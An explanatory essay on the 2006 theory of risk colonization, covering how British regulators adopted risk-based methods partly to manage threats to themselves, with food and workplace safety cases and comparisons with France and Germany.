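# "A theory of risk colonization" (2006): Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell on how regulators come to manage risks to themselves

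## What did the paper try to explain, and what are its two kinds of risk?

Risk colonization is the theory that the idea of risk has come to define what regulators regulate, how they do it and how they justify it, in good part because regulators face risks of their own. Henry Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell (2006) proposed it in *A theory of risk colonization*, published in the journal *Economy and Society*. All three had posts at or ties to the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation (CARR) at the London School of Economics. Rothstein was a research fellow there who compared how regulators handle risk, Huber was a research associate, and Gaskell was a professor of social psychology at the School. Later that year Rothstein summarized the argument for general readers in CARR's magazine, *Risk & Regulation* (2006).

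Governments had long regulated dangerous factories, food and drugs. Rothstein was struck that risk had also become a way of organizing government itself. As he put it, "the regulation of risk is turning into regulation by risk". Officials used risk to rank their tasks and defend their decisions, and publicly listed companies had to have systems for managing it.

### Britain and risk-based regulation

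The change was fairly recent. In a lecture called *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power, a professor of accounting and one of CARR's directors, said he had looked through twenty years of accountancy magazines and found that risk management became a regular topic only from the mid-1990s. He warned that this evidence was impressionistic. Power thought a series of crises had done most to bring the vocabulary into central government, notably bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) and the handling of foot and mouth disease.

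Ministers were also concerned about the cost of regulation to business. In 2004 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Gordon Brown, asked Philip Hampton to find ways of reducing inspection and paperwork without weakening protection. Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, counted 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together made more than 3 million inspections a year. Many were poorly targeted. In 2002-03 trading standards officers, who check things like shop scales and pub measures, visited only 60 per cent of high-risk premises but made over 70,000 inspections of low-risk ones. Hampton also repeated an auditors' finding that the Environment Agency inspected one pet cemetery eight times a year. Thirty-six of the 63 national regulators used some sort of risk assessment, but only 25 of those gave good performers fewer visits or lighter reporting. Hampton recommended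 that every regulator should base its enforcement on risk assessment and that nobody should inspect a business without a reason.

This approach is called risk-based regulation. A regulator estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, sets its rules, inspections or penalties accordingly, and accepts that some harm will remain.

In English food hygiene inspection, for example, officers follow the Food Standards Agency's *Food Law Code of Practice (England)* and give each kitchen points for the hazard it poses and for how well its managers control it. A café that cooks for local people gets 30 points for handling open high-risk food, meaning ready-to-eat food in which bacteria can grow, and 5 for its local clientele. If it is in decent order, it might get another 5 for hygiene, 5 for the state of the building and 10 for the officer's confidence in its management, making 55 in all.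 A care home kitchen run to the same standard gets an extra 22 because it feeds more than 20 vulnerable people, which brings its total to 77. A café with generally low standards might get 20 under each of the last three headings, for a total of 95. Under Cornwall Council's *Guide to food inspection scores*, the first café is inspected at least every 18 months, the care home every 12 months and the second café every six.

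Someone may fall ill at the good café during those 18 months. A regulator that works by risk accepts that possibility, and Power noticed that some regulators had begun to tell the public that regulation was not a form of insurance and that things could go wrong. He thought they were candid partly to protect their reputations.

Official enthusiasm continued after the article came out. In a 2006 speech to the CBI, the employers' organization, Chancellor Brown promised to apply the risk-based approach to all local authority inspections. A pilot had cut retail inspections by a third, and he promised to extend it to 70 areas. He added that, over time, risk should also guide the decision whether to regulate at all. The government announcement of the same day, which appears in Mondo Visione's *Delivering Better Regulation* (2006), pointed to a new Act under which ministers could legally require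 regulators to have regard to Hampton's principles.

Hampton argued on grounds of efficiency that inspectors should go where they can prevent the most harm. That is a good reason to score kitchens, but it does less to explain why officials had also begun to treat offenders on probation, mental health patients and child welfare as problems of risk management. Rothstein observed that people had not conventionally thought of them in that way.

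### The existing explanations

Rothstein and colleagues began from three existing explanations. One was that government talks more about risk because it has to respond to risks that are new or newly discovered. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck is usually cited for this view. In *World at Risk*, he treats "manufactured uncertainties" as the defining feature of what he called the risk society. These are dangers that modern societies produce for themselves and that people often cannot see, smell or feel. Readers sometimes credit Beck with the cruder view that the world has simply become more dangerous, which Power thought a little unfair. Power's own version was that developed countries have become much safer from natural dangers, while progress has created man-made ones that seem to call for organized control.

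The sociologist Frank Furedi took nearly the opposite position. In Rothstein's account, Furedi sees the risk society as an illusion, the product of a "climate of fear" that scaremongers promote. Beck and Furedi disagree about whether the dangers are real, but both attribute the prevalence of talk about risk to what society fears.

Another explanation is the growth of regulation. Britain had set up agencies for food, finance, health care and the privatized utilities, so bodies meant to prevent harm now oversaw more of life. This explains the amount of regulation better than it explains why regulators used the language of risk, because an agency can enforce rules without estimating probabilities.

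The remaining explanation treats risk as an organizing idea for decisions in modern societies, which Rothstein traced to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Politicians liked the idea because it promised a rational way of choosing among threats. Power was much more sceptical, and Rothstein cited him as seeing risk management as a fad, another "ritual of verification" like the audits Power had studied earlier. But Power also argued in his lecture that consumers, courts and the press had become more demanding, and that organizations responded by taking up risk management, largely to defend themselves against blame. On this point he is more a forerunner of the 2006 article than a rival to it.

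The article presents its theory as a synthesis of the three explanations. In his magazine piece, Rothstein argued more combatively that risk matters today less because threats to society have changed, in reality or in people's minds, than because of our attempts to account for how we manage them. This is a stronger claim than the synthesis, which can be true even if Beck is quite right about new hazards. Ranking the causes requires evidence about how much each of them contributed.

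### Societal and institutional risk

The article's own contribution starts from a distinction between societal risks, which are "threats to members of society and their environment", and institutional risks, which are "threats to regulatory organizations and/or the legitimacy of rules and methods of regulation". Power had drawn a similar distinction two years earlier, with auditors as his example. In his terms, an auditor's primary risk is that a company's accounts contain a material error, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation over it. Rothstein and colleagues applied the idea to regulators and widened it to include rules and methods as well as the organizations that use them.

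A single event can involve both kinds of risk. Suppose a factory press crushes a worker to death after the employer has removed its guard. The unguarded press was a societal risk because it threatened the worker, and presses like it still threaten everyone who works at them. The death also creates institutional risks, which threaten the regulator. A coroner may ask when an inspector last visited. If it was six years ago, because the scoring system had put the factory in a low band, the family's lawyers may look for negligence, newspapers may ask what the inspectorate is for, and members of parliament may lose faith in the scoring system. That loss of faith would be an institutional risk even if every official kept their job, because it threatens a method of regulation.

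The two kinds of risk do not always occur together. A hazard that nobody has noticed is a societal risk that carries little or no institutional risk for the time being. The reverse also happens. Rothstein mentioned children's activity centres, which the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, considered well managed. They still caused enough public anxiety to put the regulator's reputation at stake.

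Rothstein counted liabilities and bureaucratic failure as institutional risks, alongside loss of reputation. The same issue of the CARR magazine has an example of liability. When the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed, its liquidators sued the Bank of England over the way it had supervised the failed bank. The preliminary rulings alone stretched over fourteen years, and the case became the most expensive single set of civil proceedings in the country before the liquidators gave it up. Overdue food inspections are an example of bureaucratic failure, because they are lapses on a council's record whether or not anybody has been poisoned. The Food Standards Agency's *Local authority performance update* (2026) reports that councils still have large backlogs of inspection work.

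The term "societal risk" can also be misread, because safety engineers use it for the chance of an accident that kills many people at once, such as an explosion at a refinery next to a town. They would call the danger to a single press operator an individual risk. Rothstein and colleagues define societal risk to include that danger, along with any other threat to the public.

### Are two categories enough?

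One reason to doubt the distinction between primary and secondary risks is that a threat to a regulator's legitimacy can also threaten the public. If people stop believing a food agency, they will ignore its warnings, and businesses will have less reason to do what it asks. Power considered a version of this objection. He conceded that one could say the two risks are identical for an organization whose main asset is its reputation. But he replied that secondary risk remains an issue for the individuals inside the organization, who still have their own reasons to fear blame.

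The distinction still holds despite this objection, because it classifies threats by what they would harm. The definitions don't imply that institutional risks are trivial or that managing them is selfish. But because the two kinds of risk overlap, we can't conclude that a regulator neglected the public just because it acted to protect its legitimacy. It may have been protecting something the public needs.

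A more awkward problem is that institutional risk covers several different risks. Hampton's plan to merge 31 national regulators into seven threatened those organizations but left the legitimacy of the rules they enforced largely unaffected. A discredited scoring system damages legitimacy, though the agency may carry on using it for decades. The inspector who signed off the factory faces a third risk, to their own career. Anyone who uses institutional risk to explain a decision should say whose risk they mean.

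In *Regulation and risk* (2017), the criminologist Fiona Haines sorted risks into three types according to who or what is at risk and from what source. Actuarial risk is the possibility of harm to people or the environment from an unwanted event, such as a disease, a fall at a worksite or a toxic leak. Sociocultural risk is a threat to collective wellbeing, which includes people's sense of security and belonging. Political risk is a threat to the legitimacy of a government or political system, or to the economy that pays for it. She called these ideal types, which in practice always occur in combination, and she insisted that each is real. Serious political unrest, for example, can do as much damage as an industrial disaster. She also argued that the anti-terrorism measures of Australia, Britain and the United States after September 2001 may have served to strengthen political legitimacy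 as much as to make an attack less likely.

Societal risk clearly includes actuarial risk, such as the death at the press. Sociocultural risk fits the category less well. A town that no longer trusts its main employer to send people home alive has suffered a loss that an estimate of deaths per year doesn't measure. The phrase "threats to members of society" is broad enough to include that loss but doesn't draw attention to it.

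The difference between political and institutional risk matters for Britain in this period. Haines counted answering business complaints about red tape as part of managing political risk, because governments depend on a healthy economy. A minister who cuts inspections to please employers may therefore reduce the government's political risk while increasing the institutional risk to the inspectorate, which will have to answer for the next death. That conflict is hard to see with only two categories, because the minister and the inspectorate both look like "the regulator". But Haines's scheme has no obvious place for an agency's legal liabilities or the credibility of a particular scoring method, both of which Rothstein and colleagues wanted to pick out.

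Neither scheme is a full list of what influences regulators. Baldwin (2016), in *Driving priorities*, grouped the influences on regulators' priorities into their ways of thinking about risk, operational constraints such as resources, and the need to keep their reputation and legitimacy with politicians and the public. Only the last resembles institutional risk in the 2006 sense. An inspectorate may pass over a dangerous factory because it has too few inspectors, even if no one there has thought about blame.

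## How does risk colonization work, step by step?

The theory is an argument about what happens to regulators when other people can see their failures. It has five steps:

1. All regulation fails somewhere.
2. Demands for coherent, transparent and accountable regulation bring the failures to light.
3. Once they come to light, the failures threaten the regulator, which is to say that they create institutional risk.
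4. The regulator starts to describe the problem it regulates as a risk, which allows for some failure in advance.
5. Dealing with the threat to itself changes which dangers to the public the regulator notices. It takes on new duties, and these give it new ways to fail.

Rothstein and colleagues divide risk colonization into two stages. The first is the adoption of risk language, and the second is the feedback after it. They say only that the second stage can follow, so a regulator may stop at the first.

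### Why regulation fails, and who finds out

Rothstein took his picture of regulation from *The Government of Risk* (2001), a book he wrote with Christopher Hood and Robert Baldwin. They studied regulatory regimes, which are the organizations, rules, practices and ideas that together deal with a particular problem. They treated each regime as a control system. A thermostat is a simple control system with a target temperature, a thermometer and a switch that turns on the boiler. A regulatory regime likewise needs a standard, a way of finding out whether people meet it, and a way of changing their behaviour if they don't. In food hygiene these are the rules, the inspector's visit, and the warning or closure notice.

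A country's kitchens are harder to control than the temperature of a room. In *Colonised by Risk* (2006), a piece for the CARR magazine, Rothstein listed the usual difficulties as uncertainty, fragmented organizations, limited resources, businesses that don't comply and unintended consequences, all of which can affect a kitchen. Scientists may be unsure how much of a bacterium makes people ill. One agency writes the guidance and hundreds of councils carry it out. The inspector comes for an hour or two a year, the owner may clean up just for the visit, and strict rules may push some trade towards unregistered cooks. Inspection is even harder in hospitals. *Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016) reports an official's comment that inspectors who are present for 1 per cent of the time would need a lot of luck to spot intermittently bad care.

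So some failures are inevitable even if everyone does their job. Any particular failure may still have been avoidable, but a regulator has an obvious interest in blurring that distinction.

In a loosely organized system, a failure can go unnoticed until it is too late. Rothstein's example was the BSE controls in abattoirs, which officials failed to enforce in the early 1990s. He argued that failures went unnoticed less often as scrutiny increased. In a traditional government department, an elected minister answers for decisions, but the procedures are often opaque and it can be hard to tell which of the many bodies involved is to blame. Independent agencies have no elected head, so governments checked on them more closely to make up for this.

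Officials then had to record failures, anticipate possible ones and define new kinds of failure. For example, an inspection can be overdue only if someone has set a date for it. This is why Rothstein called "better regulation", the government's name for its reforms, a source of risk in its own right.

### Stage one: allowing for failure in advance

A regulator under this sort of scrutiny would be unwise to promise that nothing will go wrong. Rothstein used Niklas Luhmann's work to explain why the idea of risk is so useful to a regulator in that position. Luhmann starts from the fact that even rational decisions have uncertain results. Calling something a risk anticipates failure, because the decision-maker estimates beforehand how likely failure is. It also helps to legitimate failure, because a decision can be right and still turn out badly. If a surgeon has told patients that one in 200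 will die of an operation, a death is not by itself evidence of a mistake.

Regulators can use the same reasoning. A single poisoning disproves the statement that a town's restaurants are safe, but it is consistent with a forecast of five poisonings a year. Rothstein later wrote in *Exploring national cultures of risk governance* that the language of risk lets people think of a bad outcome as something other than a failure of governance. He noted that the British government had tried to define the limits of its responsibility by moving from "flood defence" to "flood risk management". Similarly, when released prisoners committed violent crimes, probation officers defended themselves by saying that their job was to manage risk, rather than claiming to secure public safety.

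The estimate that protects an agency from blame may also direct its inspectors to the most dangerous places, so the process need not be cynical. Rothstein and colleagues describe the agency as managing institutional threats "reflexively", meaning roughly that it deals with dangers its own work has created for it.

The defence works only if people still accept the forecast after somebody has been hurt, and often they don't. Beaussier and colleagues give the example of the 2014 floods on the Somerset Levels, in south-west England. The Environment Agency had been dividing its flood defence money according to risk. With the floods on television, the prime minister said that money was no object and found another £20 million for dredging and other local work, which had failed the agency's cost-benefit test.

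### Stage two: an invented example

Suppose an agency inspects guest houses for fire and gas safety. It scores 9,000 of them as low risk and leaves them uninspected so that its staff can concentrate on riskier ones. It expects one in 1,000 of the uninspected houses, or nine in total, to have a serious failure each year. If the failures are independent, the actual number will be between three and 15 in about 97 years out of 100, and the chance of a year with none is about one in 8,000.

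According to *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(5)* (2019), a Regulatory Frontlines blog post on how well these approaches perform, regulators tend to focus on their highest risks and move resources away from lower ones, which may eventually cause significant harm and political trouble.

One year there are nine failures, as forecast. Eight hurt nobody, but in the ninth a blocked boiler flue fills the bedrooms with carbon monoxide and four guests die.

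The head of the agency could point out that the forecast was correct, but this would be very badly received. Reporters discover that no inspector had visited the house. A parliamentary committee asks why the agency ignored 9,000 buildings where people sleep. That is a fair question, because the agency had forecast how many failures there would be but had paid little attention to how many people a single failure could kill.

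The agency therefore creates a new scoring category for guest houses with boilers more than 15 years old, and starts to inspect the 1,200 that fall into it every year. It also requires all 9,000 owners to send in an annual boiler certificate. These measures may well save lives, but old boilers were just as dangerous the year before, when the agency's scoring didn't account for boiler age. Rothstein and colleagues mean this kind of change when they write that managing institutional risk "sensitizes regulators to take account of societal risks in different ways".

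The new duties also expose the agency to more criticism. If 4 per cent of owners send their certificates late, the agency has 360 overdue certificates, a kind of failure that did not exist before. Inspectors checking boilers also find locked fire exits. Once they have recorded these, the agency can no longer say it did not know if someone dies behind one. The 1,200 extra visits also take up eight inspectors, at 150 visits each. If the agency has no money to hire more, other premises will wait longer, and one of them may cause the next scandal. The agency may then score owners by how late their certificates are, add fire exits to its list of priorities, and repeat the process.

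Rothstein suggested in CARR's magazine that fear may influence which dangers a regulator takes on. Psychologists have found that the public judges risks partly by how dreaded and how familiar they are. Regulators may have their own version of dread, so that a problem seems larger to them if it could lead to a front-page exposé and smaller if the public isn't interested. Some have made public anxiety part of their formal methods. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, developed a concept of "societal concerns" to quantify and respond to worries like those over children's activity centres.

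English healthcare regulation has gone through something like the invented cycle. Beaussier and colleagues report that, after severe criticism over failures of care, the regulator replaced a surveillance system of some 1,400 indicators with one of 150 and brought back regular inspections. An evaluation then found that the new system was wrong more often than it was right, and the regulator announced plans for yet another. Beaussier and colleagues attribute this persistence with scoring only partly to blame. They also point out that the law requires British regulators to base their work on risk, that each new tool looks likely to be cheaper and better than the last, and that organizations copy whatever is in fashion. The theory would predict this cycle of failure and new scoring, but other causes could also produce it.

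### How does this differ from governmentality?

Rothstein and colleagues also discuss links between their theory and governmentality, Michel Foucault's term for the forms of knowledge and technique used to govern people and organizations. Writers in this tradition study how tools such as insurance tables and risk scores make people easier to govern. Many connect the spread of risk with neoliberal politics and with the shift of responsibility from the state to individuals, known as "responsibilisation".

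Students of governmentality would share Rothstein's interest in how a scoring system turns 9,000 separate guest houses into a population that an official can sort and rank. They would emphasize that the boiler certificate makes each owner responsible for managing a risk, whereas in the theory of risk colonization the certificate matters because it gives the agency something to show the committee. The officials who do the scoring are themselves under inspection, and they use risk partly to defend themselves.

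Both readings of the certificate can be true. They differ more clearly if the neoliberal version of the argument is taken to imply that risk-based methods will weaken protection. Risk colonization does not imply this, and in the guest house example it adds to the rules. Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues (2015), in *Mobilizing risk*, found little evidence that neoliberal pressure had changed the legal goals of workplace or food safety regulation in Britain. Parliament gave workplace safety a risk-based goal in 1974, well before Margaret Thatcher's government began to cut regulation.

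### How far does the mechanism reach?

Rothstein acknowledged that the theory rests on an idealized model in which regulation is a tight system of control and officials have to record, anticipate and account for every gap. Real regimes are looser, and outsiders scrutinize them unevenly, so he expected risk ideas to take hold in some fields more than in others. Earlier research supports him. Hood and Rothstein found that only half of the six British risk regimes they studied faced substantial pressure to be more open. *The Government of Risk* covered nine regimes, ranging from dangerous dogs to pesticide residues in drinking water, and found no uniform approach even within one country, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*.

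He also warned that risk assessment is often inexact, which can make it useless as a defence. If the agency forecast nine failures a year among the guest houses but the true rate is three per 1,000, there will be about 27, and the forecast becomes evidence against the agency.

Alternatively, officials may learn to talk about risk but otherwise carry on as before. In *The risk organisation*, Huber and Rothstein (2013) found signs of this in the British environment and farming department and in English universities. Staff there could filter and reinterpret risk management until it fitted what they already believed and did. Huber and Rothstein concluded that risk management tends to be a conservative force, although its promoters had intended it to challenge organizations. In such places the first stage mostly changes the vocabulary officials use, and it is hard to see how the second would begin.

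Even where the feedback is real, it doesn't have to spiral. If ten exposed failures lead to new duties that expose five more, and each later round is half the size of the one before, the total will approach 20 and the process will fade. If ten failures instead lead to 12 more, and later rounds grow in the same proportion, the process will keep growing until the money or the public's interest runs out. As far as the evidence here shows, nobody has measured the ratio between rounds for a real agency, and the theory doesn't supply one. Rothstein was suitably cautious, writing that spiralling loops "may even emerge". Merkelsen's 2018 encyclopedia entry, *Institutional Risk*, is much bolder, calling the effect "spiraling, even pathological".

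### What would count against the spiral?

The theory could easily become impossible to refute. If an agency takes on a new danger after a scandal, one can say it is protecting itself, and if it ignores the danger, one can say the scandal wasn't bad enough. To avoid this, one has to measure public criticism separately from the agency's response.

The most useful evidence would come from pairs of hazards that kill about the same number of people, where only one has led to an inquiry. If the spiral is real, new scoring categories and duties should follow the inquiry, and those duties should lead to more recorded failures and then more duties. If regulators respond equally to both hazards, the number of deaths explains their behaviour better than institutional risk does. The spiral would also be in doubt if heavily criticized agencies usually made one correction and then stopped, or dropped old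 duties as fast as they added new ones.

The first stage can also fail. Rothstein's later work suggests that risk ideas have had little influence on French government, although France has faced similar pressures for economy and efficiency. During the 2009 flu pandemic, vaccinating a third of the population would have been enough for herd immunity, but the French health minister decided to vaccinate everyone because she had no legal grounds for choosing which third. A government that must treat citizens equally can't as easily defend itself by saying it accepted a greater risk for some of them.

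Demeritt and colleagues predict, more specifically, that an organization that both makes and enforces the rules will be keener on risk-based methods than organizations that share the work, because it has nobody else to blame. Keen adoption by regulators who can easily pass the blame would count against this, as would evidence that regulators adopted scoring simply because they had too few inspectors. Demeritt and colleagues found that motive among local councils, alongside the wish to avoid blame. They drew the prediction from the two regimes they had compared, so it would have to be tested on others.

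## Why did risk-based regulation spread in Britain, and why unevenly?

Rothstein and colleagues argue that risk-based regulation spread in Britain because governments moved regulation from ministries, where blame could get lost among many bodies, to independent agencies that had to justify what they did. Rothstein listed examples in his summary for CARR's *Something in the air?* (2006). Most of them illustrate the theory without testing it, because he chose fields where officials were under scrutiny and had also adopted risk ideas. A test needs a field where scrutiny was heavy but risk ideas spread little, or one where risk ideas came before the scrutiny.

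### The British cases

The BSE controls in abattoirs went unenforced under an older system of regulation by ministries. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was supposed to promote the food industry and protect consumers at the same time. The case shows regulation before risk colonization and is useful mainly as a contrast.

His examples of agencies that took up risk began with the Health and Safety Executive and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which developed tools for assessing risk in the 1980s. Britain's Financial Services Authority and the Housing Corporation, which funded and regulated housing associations, followed. He named the Housing Corporation without discussing it, so it adds little. The Financial Services Authority is an ambiguous example because the Blair government had itself reorganized banking regulation on explicitly risk-based lines, so the agency may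 not have adopted risk to protect itself.

Tony Blair was also dissatisfied with the result. *From the 'Neurotic' to the 'Rationalising' State* (Rothstein, Borraz and Huber, 2011) describes a 2005 speech in which he promised "risk based" regulatory action and complained that respectable companies saw the Authority as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business". Being criticised for doing too much is also an institutional risk for a regulator, but in such cases it is hard to tell the theory's explanation from the simpler one that ministers wanted less regulation.

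Probation, mental health and child welfare are better illustrations. Released prisoners committed crimes long before anyone spoke of managing the risk, so a new hazard can't explain the new vocabulary. Rothstein attributed it to outsiders increasingly holding the responsible agencies to account for failures. Rothstein later said the same of terrorism. As the security services became more accountable, British officials came to discuss it more as a matter of risk management and less as one of national security. If this is right, the spread of risk management depends on accountability, whether or not a ministry has handed its work to an independent regulator. But Rothstein didn't measure how much scrutiny had increased in any of these fields, or show that it increased before officials began to talk about risk, so a sceptic could say that they were following a fashion.

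### Workplace safety

Demeritt and colleagues came closer to a test by comparing workplace safety with food safety in Britain. They used policy documents, earlier research and about twenty interviews with regulators, and one co-author, Michael Howard, had worked in both fields for more than 25 years. Because the two regimes are in the same country, differences in political system or national legal culture can't explain why one adopted risk-based regulation more than the other.

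By the 1960s British factory law consisted of separate, detailed rules for different industries. A powered woodworking saw had to have several guards, even if it was a museum exhibit running behind a fence. Inspectors could not make a factory fully enclose a mechanically fed saw, even where this would have been cheap and much safer, because the rules didn't require it. Millions of workers had jobs that no rules covered. Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, reviewed the system in 1972, and Parliament enacted his proposals in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act brought the specialist inspectorates together in the Health and Safety Executive and replaced the detailed rules with a general duty on employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable".

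Robens knew the phrase from mining law. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal had accepted that shoring up every roadway would be unreasonably expensive. The test was whether the cost and effort of reducing a risk would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If props for one roadway cost £20,000 and remove a one in 100 chance of a death there, the employer is paying £2 million for each death prevented and would struggle to call that grossly disproportionate. If the same props remove a one in a million chance, the cost per death prevented is £20 billion, and the employer does not have to install them.

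The 1974 Act applied this reasoning to every workplace. Employers commit a crime if they expose workers to an unreasonable risk, even if nobody is hurt, but an employer who took reasonable precautions may not have broken the law even if a worker dies. But there is some evidence that courts are more likely to convict, and to punish heavily, when somebody has been harmed.

At the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station, the Executive needed to explain how it weighed risk against cost and benefit, so in 1988 it set out its reasoning in a framework called the Tolerability of Risk. Under this framework, some risks are too high to allow whatever the benefit, and some are low enough to need little further attention. Those in between are tolerable only if the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

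The framework fits the theory very well, since an agency that had to account for itself in public did so in terms of risk. The 1974 duty fits less well. Robens borrowed it from the industry he ran and wanted to use it to extend protection. Demeritt and colleagues point out that there was little precedent or political pressure for such a goal at the time. Accountability seems to explain why the Executive elaborated the principle and kept it, even after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 oil workers in 1988, but not where the principle came from.

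### Food safety

Food law has a different goal from workplace safety law. Public outrage at adulterated food, such as flour thinned with white lead, led Parliament in 1872 to ban the sale of food "injurious to health", and every food law since has kept the ban. A business that sells unsafe food can defend itself by proving that it made all reasonable checks, but not by arguing that a further check would have cost too much for the safety it added. An employer can make that argument about a machine guard.

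BSE gave the government an opportunity to change this. Lord Phillips, who led the official inquiry, wrote that government aims to reduce risk to a level acceptable to the reasonable consumer, not to zero. But Philip James, whose 1997 report led to the Food Standards Agency, had blamed the crisis on the ministry's conflicting duties, poor coordination and patchy enforcement. He recommended organizing the new agency like the Health and Safety Executive, but he accepted the existing goal of food law without question and barely used the word "risk". The agency has been in an awkward position ever since. In 2006 it told the public that "there is no such thing as zero risk", but in 2011 it described itself as responsible for "ensuring your food is safe to eat".

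Inspection is more mixed. Local councils score kitchens by risk, but meat inspectors examine every carcass. When Demeritt and colleagues wrote, the inspectors' checklist was about 50 years old, and many of the diseases on it had become rare or mattered little to human health. The EU had agreed more risk-based rules for pigs but not yet for other animals.

These results are a problem for the simplest version of the 2006 argument. Risk did not change the goal of food law, even though the Food Standards Agency was an independent body that replaced a disgraced ministry at a time when ministers were promoting risk as the basis of good regulation. If moving regulation from a ministry to an agency were enough, risk should have changed the goal of food law at least as much as that of workplace law. Part of the reason it didn't is that an agency can't rewrite an Act of Parliament or an EU regulation.

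### Who can pass on the blame?

Demeritt and colleagues found blame avoidance at the Health and Safety Executive. After 23 Chinese cockle-pickers drowned in Morecambe Bay in 2004, the agency revised its guidance and stepped up enforcement. But a spokesman also said that nobody could be wholly sure it would not happen again on such a long coastline, adding, "You can't eliminate risk, life is full of risk." A senior inspector told the researchers that risk-based methods helped to justify the choice of where to inspect, both to businesses that wanted lighter regulation and to unions worried about safety.

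The Food Standards Agency needs this defence less. It writes guidance, but councils do most of the inspecting and businesses bear the legal duty, so when people fall ill the agency can often point to somebody who broke the rules. Ministers also tend to want the Health and Safety Executive to do less, which gives it a reason to explain why doing less is enough. They are more likely to want the Food Standards Agency to do more when food is in the news.

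Councils can't pass blame down to another inspectorate, and they took up risk scoring early. This pattern is the basis for the prediction that organizations with nobody else to blame will be keenest to adopt risk-based regulation. It also suggests a change to the 2006 account, because an independent agency may be able to pass on blame as well as any ministry. Rothstein's remark that blame gets lost in fragmented systems also suggests this change.

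Meat inspection fits the blame explanation less well. The Food Standards Agency has moved least towards risk-based regulation in slaughterhouses, where one would expect it to have moved furthest, because it runs inspection there itself and has no council to blame. Demeritt and colleagues explain this by the influence of vets, who defended the inspection of every animal, and by EU rules that required it. The agency did support reform, so it may have wanted a risk-based system but lacked the power to introduce one. The blame explanation could therefore still account for what regulators want, but not for everything they do, which also depends on who writes their rules.

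A comparison of two regimes can't show how much of the difference is due to blame, because workplace and food safety also differ in their laws, professions and interest groups. Demeritt and colleagues inferred the Food Standards Agency's motives partly from how the system divides responsibility.

### Rival explanations

Some critics regard risk-based regulation as disguised deregulation. Steve Tombs and David Whyte have argued that it served big business in workplace safety, and Demeritt and colleagues concede that they have a point. In 2011 ministers proposed to cut workplace inspections by a third and presented this as removing red tape, while the chief executive of the Health and Safety Executive talked of "even better targeting". But the language of targeting may also have helped the agency resist deeper cuts from politicians who wanted to dismantle the system. If so, ministers' push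 for deregulation created an institutional risk for the agency, which it managed by presenting its work as risk-based.

A simple account based on business power explains the uneven spread less well. Independent reviews of workplace law found that employers and unions both wanted to keep the 1974 framework. They are organized enough to strike a bargain, and they share an interest in trading some safety against profits and jobs. Nobody can make such a bargain on behalf of all food consumers. In the mid-2000s, the Food Standards Agency's Consumer Committee claimed to speak for consumers and openly challenged the board, but it was soon replaced by a committee with a narrower remit. Food companies have not pressed for a risk-based legal goal either. Supermarkets fear consumer campaigns, and large manufacturers can bear the cost of strict rules more easily than their smaller competitors.

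EU law mostly reinforced what Britain was already doing. It required food to be safe, as British law had since 1872. In workplace safety, a 1989 directive implied that employers should remove hazards regardless of cost. The European Commission challenged the British rule that employers must ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable", but lost in court in 2007. EU law therefore helps to explain why Britain's food and workplace safety regimes stayed different, but not why risk-based regulation spread.

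The Commission has since adopted its own risk-based approach to artificial intelligence, and its reasons help to test the theory. Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, used documents and expert interviews to reconstruct how the Commission came to ban some uses of AI and tightly control others it classed as high-risk. She concluded that neither rational problem-solving nor the search for legitimacy fully explains the choice. Sorting AI by risk also helped the Commission to build a common European market with trustworthiness as its trademark, which UiB's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act* connects with competition against the United States and China. Legitimacy may still have been a partial motive, but the Commission was designing rules for a new market and had no record of failed AI inspections to defend, so this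 is not the kind of case where the 2006 theory should work best.

The best-documented way that risk scoring spread within Britain is imitation. Many council inspectors inspected both workplaces and kitchens, and from the late 1980s they adapted the workplace scoring system for food. The Department of Health copied the councils' practice into a national code in the 1990s, Hampton presented it as a model, and the government then made risk-based inspection a legal requirement for almost all regulators. As the practice spread, its purpose changed from rationing council inspectors' time to reducing the burden on business, which was the ministers' aim.

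Once the law required risk-based inspection, an agency's use of it was no longer good evidence that the agency wanted to avoid blame. Agencies that adopted it before then are more informative. Demeritt and colleagues concluded that these agencies did so mostly by choice, because they believed in proportionate enforcement, had too few inspectors and wanted to deflect blame. The researchers did not say which reason mattered most.

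### France, Germany and the Netherlands

Comparisons with other countries show that accountability does not have to lead to risk-based regulation. Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2013), in *Risk and the limits of governance*, found that risk-based approaches had "colonised" British government but were used much less widely in France and Germany. They related the difference to how each country's norms and systems of accountability deal with identifying and accepting bad outcomes. Accepting them is harder, because although an inquiry can expose a failure in any country, a regulator gains little by calling the failure an acceptable risk if the courts or the constitution bar it from accepting risks on other people's behalf.

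In Germany the obstacle is the doctrine of *Schutzpflicht*, the state's duty to protect people from danger. Rothstein traces it to the liberal idea that protection from danger was one of the few good reasons for the Prussian state to interfere in people's lives. Under the doctrine, the state must act if there is a danger and may not act otherwise. Courts tolerate very small "residual" risks but have no way of weighing larger ones against cost. When opponents of nuclear power challenged the safety of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, the courts gave inconsistent judgments on what risk was acceptable.

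Krieger (2013), in *The limits and variety of risk‐based governance*, compared flood management in Germany and England because, at first sight, it looks like a prime example of risk colonizing policy across Europe. German policy does use a probability, since the state commits to protecting people against any flood that occurs at least once in 100 years. But it owes everyone this protection, so a thinly populated valley gets the same standard as a city. A risk-based policy would take into account that the same flood would do far more damage in the city.

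French governments are constrained differently, because the public expects the state to provide security and the constitution guarantees equality. Rothstein notes that France can't easily direct its anti-terrorism work at the groups most vulnerable to extremism, because the state formally refuses to distinguish between its citizens. French ministries have instead set up early warning systems and crisis units to catch the first signs of failure. These also help manage institutional risk, but without telling the public in advance how much failure to expect.

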